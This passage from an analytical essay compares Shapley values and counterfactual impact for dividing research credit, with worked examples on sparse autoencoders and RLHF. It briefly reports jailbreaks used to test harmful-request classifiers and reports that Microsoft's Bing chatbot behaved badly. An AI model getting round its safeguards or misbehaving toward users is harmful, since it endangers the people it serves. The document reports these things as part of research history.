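$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[v(N) - 1\bigr].$$

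That is 0.05 if she builds on the colleague's work and −0.4 if she doesn't. She chooses the better route, but only because she would be fined for taking the other one. The model doesn't allow negative credit, and few funders could fine a researcher for publishing a clumsy proof.

The theorem doesn't apply to counterfactual payment either, because counterfactual payment isn't efficient. If nobody else would have produced the result, she earns 1 by building on the colleague's work and 0.1 by her own route. But the funder would also owe the colleague 0.9, since she would have used her own route without him, so it would pay a total of 1.9 for a result worth 1.

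### Why unfair credit can spread researchers better

Researchers also choose which problem to work on, and Kleinberg and Oren (2011), in *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit*, studied how credit affects that choice. Scientists complain that some questions get too much credit and that famous people get too much of the credit for shared discoveries (the Matthew effect). Kleinberg and Oren found that both distortions can make a community more productive.

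In *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects*, Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018) model researchers who each pick one problem. Problem $j$ has importance $w_j$, and researcher $i$ solves it with probability $p_{ij}$, independently of the others. If several researchers solve it, they split $w_j$ equally. This equal split is a case of the Shapley value, for the same reason that Newton and Leibniz get half each.

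Suppose there are two researchers and two problems. Anyone who tries the easy problem solves it, and it is worth 100. The hard problem is worth 400, but each attempt has only a 10% chance of success, so one attempt is worth 40 on average. If both researchers take the easy problem, each gets 50, so neither wants to switch to the hard problem for an average of 40. Together they produce 100, but they would produce 140 on average if they worked on different problems.

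A community can fix this by overvaluing the hard problem. If it gives 600 units of credit for a solution worth 400, an attempt at the problem earns 60 on average, and one researcher moves to it. *The Authorship Dilemma* (2012) gives this finding as a reason why some fields seem to care too much about highly technical problems.

Fame can have the same effect. Suppose that when both researchers solve the easy problem, people give the better-known one 70% of the credit. The other then expects 30 from the easy problem and 40 from the hard one, so they switch to the hard one. Hill and Stein found that credit was similarly skewed towards well-known labs in races between biologists.

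Kleinberg and Oren proved that equal splitting always produces at least half of the best possible total in this model. Giving every discoverer full credit can be far worse. Suppose ten researchers choose among ten problems that anyone can solve, nine worth 1 and one worth 1.2. With full credit, all ten choose the same problem and produce 1.2 instead of the possible 10.2. Carmon and colleagues show that a small penalty for sharing doesn't help. With 90% credit for a shared discovery, the popular problem still earns each researcher 1.08, more than the 1 they would get for solving another problem alone.

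This is a reason to doubt that the Shapley split is too harsh on simultaneous discoverers. Carmon and colleagues suspect that real credit is much more generous than an even split, because people who cite one paper tend to cite the other too. They also added a penalty for researchers who get beaten to a result. For equally able researchers, this penalty cut the worst-case loss from a factor of 2 to below 1.5.

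Counterfactual payment does well here. Researchers earn nothing for solving an easy problem that someone else has already solved, so the second researcher chooses the hard one, and the funder pays 140 on average for work worth 140. But this only works if researchers know who is working on what. Otherwise, both may pick the easy problem and get nothing.

Distorted credit is even more demanding, because whoever sets it has to know how important and how difficult every problem is. Finding the best assignment of researchers is also computationally hard in general. Kleinberg and Oren's result is a reason not to assume that unequal credit is harmful, but a committee can't use it alone to decide how unequal credit should be.

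### Credit inside a team

Too many people may compete for a discovery, but people who work together on one may each put in too little effort. *Credit Attribution and Collaborative Work* (Ozerturk and Yildirim, 2019) models a team that works until it makes a breakthrough worth 1. Outsiders see the breakthrough but not who did the work, so they credit each member according to the effort they expect that person to have made. The shares add up to 1.

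Those shares are too small to bring out the best effort. A member who works harder brings the breakthrough forward, and everyone on the team gains from that, but the member gets only a fraction of the benefit. Ozerturk and Yildirim find that the ideal credit for member $i$ is

$$1 + \frac{\text{what the other members spend on effort per year}}{r},$$

where $r$ is the rate at which the team discounts the future. The 1 is the full value of the breakthrough. The rest is there because an earlier breakthrough also saves the other members work. Each member should therefore get more than all the credit.

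Take two equally able researchers with a discount rate of 5% a year. Each chooses an effort $x$, which is also the yearly rate at which that person makes breakthroughs, and pays $x^2/2$ a year for it. With the value of the breakthrough set at 100, the model gives these results:

| Credit for each researcher | Total credit | Average wait | Value after effort costs and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (Shapley value) | 100 | 4.4 years | 77.3 |
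| 100 (counterfactual impact, if both are necessary) | 200 | 3.0 years | 79.7 |
| 140 (ideal) | 280 | 2.5 years | 80.0 |

The ideal credit shortens the wait by almost two years but adds only 2.7 to the value, because the researchers also work much harder. Ozerturk and Yildirim assume that giving credit costs nothing, which may be roughly true of praise. But a funder paying money would do better with the Shapley value here, because the ideal credit requires an extra 180 in payments for that 2.7 gain.

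Their model also has the strange result that more able members work less and receive less credit on projects where extra effort gets harder only slowly. In one of their examples, three members have abilities of 3.1, 3.05 and 3, and the least able does 37% of the work while the most able does 30%. If outsiders expected the most able member to do the most work, she would work even harder than they expected, so their belief can't be stable. On difficult projects, the more able members work more and receive more credit.

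Credit can also go wrong when teammates help each other. *Regulating Spillovers in Teamwork* (Ozerturk and Yildirim, 2024) models teams in which each person's effort also makes their partner more effective. The more able person gets too much of the credit if they help each other very little, and too little if they help each other a lot. A manager might therefore want to limit how much teammates share, contrary to the usual advice. In the model, when one person is twice as able as the other, the best division is two thirds to one third, but outsiders arrive at it only if about 29% of each person's effort spills over to the partner.

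Coauthors already seem to get more than their Shapley shares. Ozerturk and Yildirim cite a study of 661 MIT faculty members in which each collaborator could expect about 70% of full credit. NBER's *Scientific Teamwork* calculates that if each of $n$ authors got $1/n$ of the credit, scientists who wanted as many citations as possible should, on average, have avoided teams of more than three. Yet scientists kept joining larger teams.

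Generous credit for joint work can lead people to collaborate when they would produce more separately. If Alice and Bob each get 70% of the joint project's 15, they each receive 10.5, more than the 10 each would get from a separate project. Both then prefer to collaborate, and the total falls from 20 to 15. A funder that follows Ozerturk and Yildirim's advice to reward teams heavily therefore has to check that each team produces more together than its members would separately.

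### Paying after the fact

All these schemes need somebody to estimate what the work was worth, which is easier once it is finished. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed certificates of impact for this purpose, and Sempere later applied them to GiveWell's dilemma. Whoever does something good declares that a certificate for it exists and that they own it, and philanthropists can then buy it. The announcement can be a line at the end of a blog post.

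Christiano and Katja Grace tried this in 2015 with the Impact Purchase, which offered $10,000 for completed projects. *$10k of Experimental EA Funding* told sellers to accept an offer only if they would be willing to undo the good their project had done in exchange for the money. Sellers therefore didn't have to work out how the buyers would otherwise have spent the money.

Members of a group could divide a certificate in any way they all agreed on, and each could then sell up to half of their share. Individuals could also sell part of a project, as Ben Kuhn did when he sold half of the impact of his review of research on donation matching. He joked that people should now consider the review only half as good a deed.

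Pricing EA Melbourne, a local effective altruism group, still took a lot of judgement. The buyers assumed that its two founders, Ryan Carey and Brayden McLean, were almost entirely responsible for founding it. They left out both the help other people gave in running the group and the good it did after the six months they assessed, and treated these omissions as cancelling out. They valued the founders' work at $70,000, a dollar for every dollar of donations they thought it had produced. In the next round they bought another seventieth for $1,700, which implies a value of $119,000 for the whole.

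A valuation like this can bring back double counting. Under Christiano's proposal, the donors whose gifts the buyers counted could issue certificates for those gifts, and a second buyer could pay for the same $70,000. This can happen even though the shares of each certificate add up to 100%, because two certificates can cover the same good. Two teams that made the same discovery could also each issue a certificate, and a buyer would still need Shapley values, counterfactual impact or some other rule to price them.

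Later organisers used contracts to settle more of the division. Everyone who founds, funds or helps a project negotiates a share, and the certificate records it so that a buyer can check it. This guarantees that the shares add up, but their sizes depend on bargaining power. In the example of the funder and two labs, the funder could threaten to go to lab B, so lab A could bargain for 40 at most.

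Contracts also let investors pay for work before anyone knows if it will succeed. On Manifund, a project can open with an auction in which investors bid for shares at different valuations. The bids with the highest valuations win, and every winner buys at the lowest winning valuation. Suppose investors offer $3,000 at a valuation of $10,000, $5,000 at $8,000 and $4,000 at $6,000. The $3,000 and $5,000 bids buy the whole project at $8,000, giving those investors 37.5% and 62.5%. If a philanthropist later pays $20,000 for the project, the investors receive $7,500 and $12,500 as a reward for taking the early risk.

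It is less clear what the buyer gets. Somebody who buys the certificate for a village water pump doesn't become the person who built it, and the builder may resent the suggestion that they do. One answer is to sell only the credit for funding the project and leave the rest with the people who did the work. A funder who gave alignment researchers one-year grants of about $14,000 to $20,000 announced in advance that he would sell the impact of having funded the successful ones.

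Buying finished work encourages new work only if people expect the payment while they are still deciding what to do. In Impact Markets' *Summer 2022 EA Forum Contest*, only three of the 20 valid submissions were new articles, and the organisers were fairly sure they had caused those three. The other 17 already existed, so paying for them could reward their authors but couldn't have caused them to be written.

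Another trial funded small projects through the blog Astral Codex Ten. One organiser rated it six out of ten. They wanted more frequent evaluations and a way for people who aren't accredited investors to trade shares.

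## Two alignment results scored both ways

Anyone who wants to buy a share of a finished result, or award a prize for it, has to estimate what each group would have done without the others. Two alignment results are documented well enough to try this: sparse autoencoders, a tool for looking inside language models, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training them.

### Sparse autoencoders, measured in months

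A language model computes with long lists of numbers called activations. A single number rarely stands for a single idea, apparently because the model represents more concepts, or features, than the list has numbers. Researchers call this superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network meant to separate these features. It rewrites each list using a larger set of learned features, and training penalises it for reconstructing the list badly and for using many features at once. Researchers hope each learned feature will match something a person can recognise.

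Anthropic published an influential study of superposition in 2022. That December, in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data they had built from known features, with twice as many features as dimensions. With the right settings, the autoencoder recovered almost all of the features. Their results on a small real language model were unclear. They did the work at Conjecture, an AI safety company, and published an unfinished report so that others could start building on it.

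Two teams then got the method to work on real language models within about three weeks of each other. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), including Sharkey, released the preprint of *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September 2023. At the start of October, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) published Anthropic's version, *Towards Monosemanticity*, which broke down a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,000 features.

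Somebody else would probably have found the method eventually, so it makes sense to value each coalition by how many months it brings the result forward. Suppose, for illustration, that without either team the result would have arrived in September 2024. Going by the actual publication dates, the September team alone brings it forward by 12 months, Anthropic alone by 11 (rounding the gap between their papers up to a month), and both together by 12.

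Without the September team, the world would have waited one more month, so that team's counterfactual impact is 12 − 11 = 1 month. Anthropic's is 12 − 12 = 0. The Shapley values are

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 12 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times (12 - 11) = 6.5 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{2} \times 11 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times (12 - 12) = 5.5.$$

The two counterfactual impacts add up to one month, although the teams together saved twelve. This is usual for simultaneous discoveries. If one funder had paid for both teams, and neither would have done the work otherwise, the funder's counterfactual impact would be all twelve months.

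Changing the fallback date affects only the Shapley values. If the result would otherwise have arrived $T$ months after September 2023, those values are $(T+1)/2$ and $(T-1)/2$.

| Result would otherwise have arrived | Counterfactual, September team | Counterfactual, Anthropic | Shapley, September team | Shapley, Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| September 2024 | 1 | 0 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
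| September 2025 | 1 | 0 | 12.5 | 11.5 |

Counterfactual impact is easier to estimate here because it depends on the gap between publication dates, while the Shapley values require a guess about what the rest of the field would have done. Some evidence suggests that the fallback date was early. Other researchers had used related methods on language models' activations by 2021, and Sharkey and colleagues cite a mathematical proof and a 2022 study from a neighbouring field that had reached a similar result about autoencoders. Once superposition was a well-known problem, a third team might have needed only a few more months.

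Dates also leave out the differences between the two papers. Suppose Anthropic's more detailed demonstration was worth an extra three months of progress. Anthropic's work alone is then worth 14 months, and both teams' work together is worth 15. Anthropic's counterfactual impact rises from 0 to 3 and its Shapley value from 5.5 to 8.5, while the September team's credits don't change.

### Adding the interim report

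The 2022 interim report has not yet received its own share of the credit. Its influence on Anthropic is hard to judge. Trenton Bricken commented on the report before publication and later reproduced its result on artificial data, but Bricken and colleagues describe the interim work as an independent investigation prompted by Anthropic's study of superposition.

Suppose that without the interim report, the September team would have produced nothing before the fallback date and Anthropic would have been three months slower. Anthropic is then worth 8 alone and 11 with the interim report. The interim report and the September team are worth 12 together and nothing separately. These figures give the first two rows below. The last two rows also credit Anthropic with its 2022 study, on the extreme assumption that nobody would have worked on the problem without that study.

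| Months of credit | Interim report | September team | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual, 2023 paper only | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley, 2023 paper only | 3.8 | 2.3 | 5.8 |
| Counterfactual, with the 2022 study | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Shapley, with the 2022 study | 1.8 | 0.3 | 9.8 |

If Anthropic gets credit only for its 2023 paper, the top contributor depends on the measure. The interim report has the largest counterfactual impact, because nothing else would have made up for its absence. Anthropic has no counterfactual impact, because somebody else published first, but it has the largest Shapley value, because it could have done most of the work alone.

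Anthropic's counterfactual impact is 0 if the calculation removes only its 2023 paper, and 12 if it also removes its 2022 study. Both figures are correct. A manager deciding in early 2023 whether to continue the project needed the figure of 0, because the 2022 study was already public. Someone assessing Anthropic's interpretability research as a whole would need the figure of 12.

Sharkey worked on both the interim report and the September paper, so scoring by team splits his contribution between them. If neither would have happened without him, removing him leaves only Anthropic's 8 months, so his counterfactual impact is 12 − 8 = 4 months.

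### What a month turned out to be worth

A twelve-month head start is only valuable if the method is, and later evidence has made the method look less valuable than many people expected in 2023.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of whether sparse autoencoders helped classifiers detect harmful requests. They tested the classifiers on new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. Classifiers that used the autoencoders' features did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. The method had also disappointed on other tasks, and the team stopped treating basic research on it as a priority. The autoencoders did help it quickly find misleading patterns in its training data, but the team thought it could probably have found these without them.

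Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Simple baselines did better than sparse autoencoders on average at classification and about as well at spotting bad data, though autoencoders might still be useful for other tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that standard measures of autoencoder quality were similar for trained language models and models with random weights. High scores are therefore weak evidence that the features reflect anything a model has learned.

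The 2022 result on artificial data is also less convincing now. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues ran their own test with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. But it is still unclear how useful the method is. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey from October, cites recent attempts to use it to remove knowledge from models, strengthen their refusals and filter training data.

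These comparisons with baselines apply counterfactual reasoning to methods. If a linear probe would have done the job, the autoencoder adds little, just as a researcher adds little when the next applicant is nearly as good. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who disagreed with part of the DeepMind team's interpretation, argued that if the better baseline is itself an interpretability method, credit moves from sparse autoencoders to that method. If the baseline has nothing to do with interpretability, he said, people should think less of the whole field.

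He also thought the team had tested the wrong thing, because even perfect features might not have beaten ordinary probes at classification. He sees more promise in cases where nobody has the data to train a probe, such as stopping a classifier from relying on gender without any examples that isolate gender. He had done this with autoencoders, but deleting gendered words turned out to work well too. He still thinks the general argument holds, but he is less confident that the technique will work on harder cases.

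All this changes the total credit the teams divide, but not their relative shares. Suppose a month's head start seemed worth 10 units in 2023 and seems worth 2 now. The two teams' Shapley values fall from 65 and 55 to 13 and 11, and their counterfactual impacts from 10 and 0 to 2 and 0. The value of a month could even be negative. Smith and colleagues say the best justification for the field's large investment in sparse autoencoders was the hope that they would transform interpretability. If the early result drew people away from better work, each month of head start did some harm. At −1 a month, the teams' Shapley values would be −6.5 and −5.5. That is probably too harsh, because if people were going to try the method anyway, starting a year earlier also meant learning its limits a year earlier.

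### What would have happened without RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing a model's answers. A second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until he left at the start of 2021. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. Two months later, in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work against people in AI safety who thought it had done more harm than good by making AI more profitable.

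He says RLHF would have arrived eventually, because companies would have developed it, or some cruder substitute, once it mattered to their business. His team gained an earlier start on harder problems such as debate, a proposed training method that builds directly on RLHF and has AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He thinks that in most of science and engineering, the main effect anyone has is to make things happen sooner. His "wild" guess is that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

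Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued about this at length. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, and gave RLHF most of the credit. He doubted that others would soon have done the same, because Anthropic was the only other capabilities lab to set up its own RLHF pipeline in the year and a half after GPT-3, and it had many of the same people.

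Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought they would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also objected to how Habryka assigned credit. If ChatGPT gets credit for $10 billion of investment, then OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, Microsoft's money and the invention of the transformer should get credit for large sums too, and the total would far exceed the actual investment.

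Another commenter pointed out that counterfactual impacts can legitimately add up to more than the total, as they do for two founders who each needed the other. So Christiano's objection doesn't refute a counterfactual estimate of $10 billion, though it would be a good objection if the figure were offered as a share. He later conceded that if a hundred independent causes each shift investment by about $10 billion in either direction, their combined effect is typically about $100 billion, not $1 trillion, because many of them cancel out.

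Once Habryka explained that he was counting $200–500 billion of yearly investment in AI, Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised it by 2–5%. Their disagreement then narrowed, with Christiano estimating that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks and Habryka estimating eight to sixteen.

Two comparisons gave some evidence about a world without RLHF. OpenAI had offered one model trained on highly rated answers and a later one trained with RLHF. Christiano thought the difference between them was modest, and one regular user had noticed a much bigger improvement when OpenAI first moved from raw models to trained ones. But the two models may also have differed in other ways. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which apparently hadn't been trained with RLHF, behaved so badly that Habryka called it economically unviable. Others replied that Microsoft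 had trained it poorly, since it repeated itself more than older models that also lacked RLHF.

### Results that also do harm

A sharper objection in the same thread was that RLHF must have been either neutral or harmful. If others would have developed it anyway, Christiano's work changed nothing, and if they wouldn't have, it sped up AI. He answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that harms have to be weighed against benefits. Replaceability reduces his responsibility for both. It would be inconsistent to say that RLHF's safety benefits depended on his team but its commercial effects would have happened anyway, unless the two would have arrived at different times. Christiano does claim such a difference, saying that his team did the work before it was commercially important and that companies would have done it once it was.

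Suppose a safety team develops RLHF, a product team sells models trained with it, and follow-up researchers use it to study harder safety problems. Each coalition's value is relative to a world where somebody else develops RLHF later. Each month sooner that the follow-up research starts adds 1, and each month sooner that powerful AI arrives subtracts 4. In the optimistic version, the research starts 12 months sooner and powerful AI arrives half a month sooner. In the pessimistic version, the research starts 2 months sooner and powerful AI arrives 3 months sooner. The half month and the three months are near the middle of Christiano's and Habryka's ranges for ChatGPT, and the other figures are invented.

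| | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Value of safety team and follow-up researchers | 12 | 2 |
| Value of safety team and product team | −2 | −12 |
| Value of all three | 10 | −10 |
| Counterfactual impact, safety team | 10 | −10 |
| Counterfactual impact, product team | −2 | −12 |
| Counterfactual impact, follow-up researchers | 12 | 2 |
| Shapley value, safety team | 5 | −5 |
| Shapley value, product team | −1 | −6 |
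| Shapley value, follow-up researchers | 6 | 1 |

All the other coalitions are worth zero. Even in the optimistic version, one coalition has a negative value. Each piece of value needs exactly two players, so every counterfactual impact is twice the Shapley value and the two always have the same sign. Switching measures therefore can't settle whether RLHF was good, which depends on the timing. Some of Christiano's comments on timing weaken his case. He had expected debate to start working on fairly small language models, but it needed models roughly a hundred times larger. He considers this the best argument that the early start achieved little, since people could have waited and worked on other things.

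Percentages of credit stop making sense when benefits and harms are close. If the benefit and the harm were both 2, the safety team would get 0, the follow-up researchers 1 and the product team −1. These add up to zero, so they can't be expressed as percentages of the total.

The two measures can have opposite signs when someone else would have done the harm. Suppose, under the pessimistic figures, that a rival lab could have supplied the product team with RLHF just as soon but wouldn't have worked with the follow-up researchers. The harm of 12 then happens with or without the safety team, while the benefit of 2 still depends on it. The safety team's counterfactual impact is −10 − (−12) = +2, but its Shapley value is −1, which is half the benefit (+1) plus a sixth of the harm (−2). A researcher deciding whether to join the team should use the +2, provided the rival really would have gone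 ahead. If the rival was only copying the safety team, the counterfactual impact is −10. Habryka doubted that OpenAI's rivals would have gone ahead, and thought that even John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued strongly that it would speed up commercialisation.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, makes a broader case against practical alignment work, comparing it to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. Nobody would build bombs that exploded at random, and few companies would invest in chatbots that behaved as badly as Microsoft's Tay in 2016. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. This is a good reason to give some coalitions of safety researchers and companies a negative value. But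 we can infer little from it about any one researcher's counterfactual impact, because companies had their own commercial reasons to make chatbots behave.

Christiano also doubts that a delay would have been worth much, because he expects that holding AI back for a while would lead to faster and more abrupt progress later. If he is right, the 4 in the table is too high.

### Whether to fund a fifth team

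The decisions in both these cases are long past, but a funder choosing what to support now has to work with probabilities. Suppose $N$ teams try to solve a problem worth $V$, and each independently succeeds with probability $p$. A second solution adds no value.

One team changes the outcome only if it succeeds and all the others fail, so its expected counterfactual impact is

$$V p (1-p)^{N-1}.$$

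The chance that at least one team succeeds is $1-(1-p)^N$. The teams are interchangeable, so each has an equal share of that:

$$\frac{V\,\bigl[1-(1-p)^N\bigr]}{N}.$$

For five teams that each have a 30% chance of success, each team's counterfactual impact is $0.072V$ and its Shapley value is $0.166V$. Now suppose four teams are already funded, and the fifth could do other work worth $0.1V$ instead. The expected total is $0.760V + 0.1V = 0.860V$ if the fifth team does the other work, and $0.832V$ if it joins the four. Using the Shapley value to decide would therefore lead to a mistake, because 0.166 is more than 0.1 and the fifth team would be funded to join the others.

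| Teams on the problem | Chance that somebody solves it | Added by the last team | Shapley value of each team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | $0.300V$ | $0.300V$ |
| 2 | 51.0% | $0.210V$ | $0.255V$ |
| 3 | 65.7% | $0.147V$ | $0.219V$ |
| 4 | 76.0% | $0.103V$ | $0.190V$ |
| 5 | 83.2% | $0.072V$ | $0.166V$ |
| 9 | 96.0% | $0.017V$ | $0.107V$ |

A funder who went by the last column would keep adding teams until there were nine. With nine teams available, putting all of them on the problem would produce $0.960V$, while putting four on the problem and five on other work would produce $1.260V$. The Shapley value is still a reasonable way to divide the prize afterwards. If the teams that succeed split it equally, each team's expected share equals its Shapley value.

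The two measures nearly agree for a very hard problem that few people work on, because two teams will almost never both succeed. If five teams each have a 1% chance of success, each team's counterfactual impact is $0.0096V$ and its Shapley value is $0.0098V$.

The value of $V$ depends on what people outside the funder's reach will do. If another group would solve the problem in a few years anyway, $V$ is only the value of having the solution sooner, as with sparse autoencoders. Suppose this halves $V$ but doesn't change the value of the other work, which is then worth $0.2V$. Only two teams should then work on the problem, since the second adds $0.21V$ and a third would add only $0.147V$.

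The most doubtful assumption is that the teams succeed or fail independently, because teams that share an approach tend to fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the approach can work, and that each team has a 60% chance of success if it can. Each team still has a 30% chance overall, but the fifth team adds only $0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.4^4 V = 0.0077V$, about a ninth as much as before. Its Shapley value falls much less, to $0.099V$.

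A fifth team with a different approach would be worth far more. If its 30% chance of success doesn't depend on whether the shared approach works, it raises the overall chance of success by 0.3 times the probability that the other four all fail. That probability is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4^4 = 0.513$, so the team adds $0.154V$. This is more than the $0.1V$ it would produce elsewhere, so the funder should pay for it.
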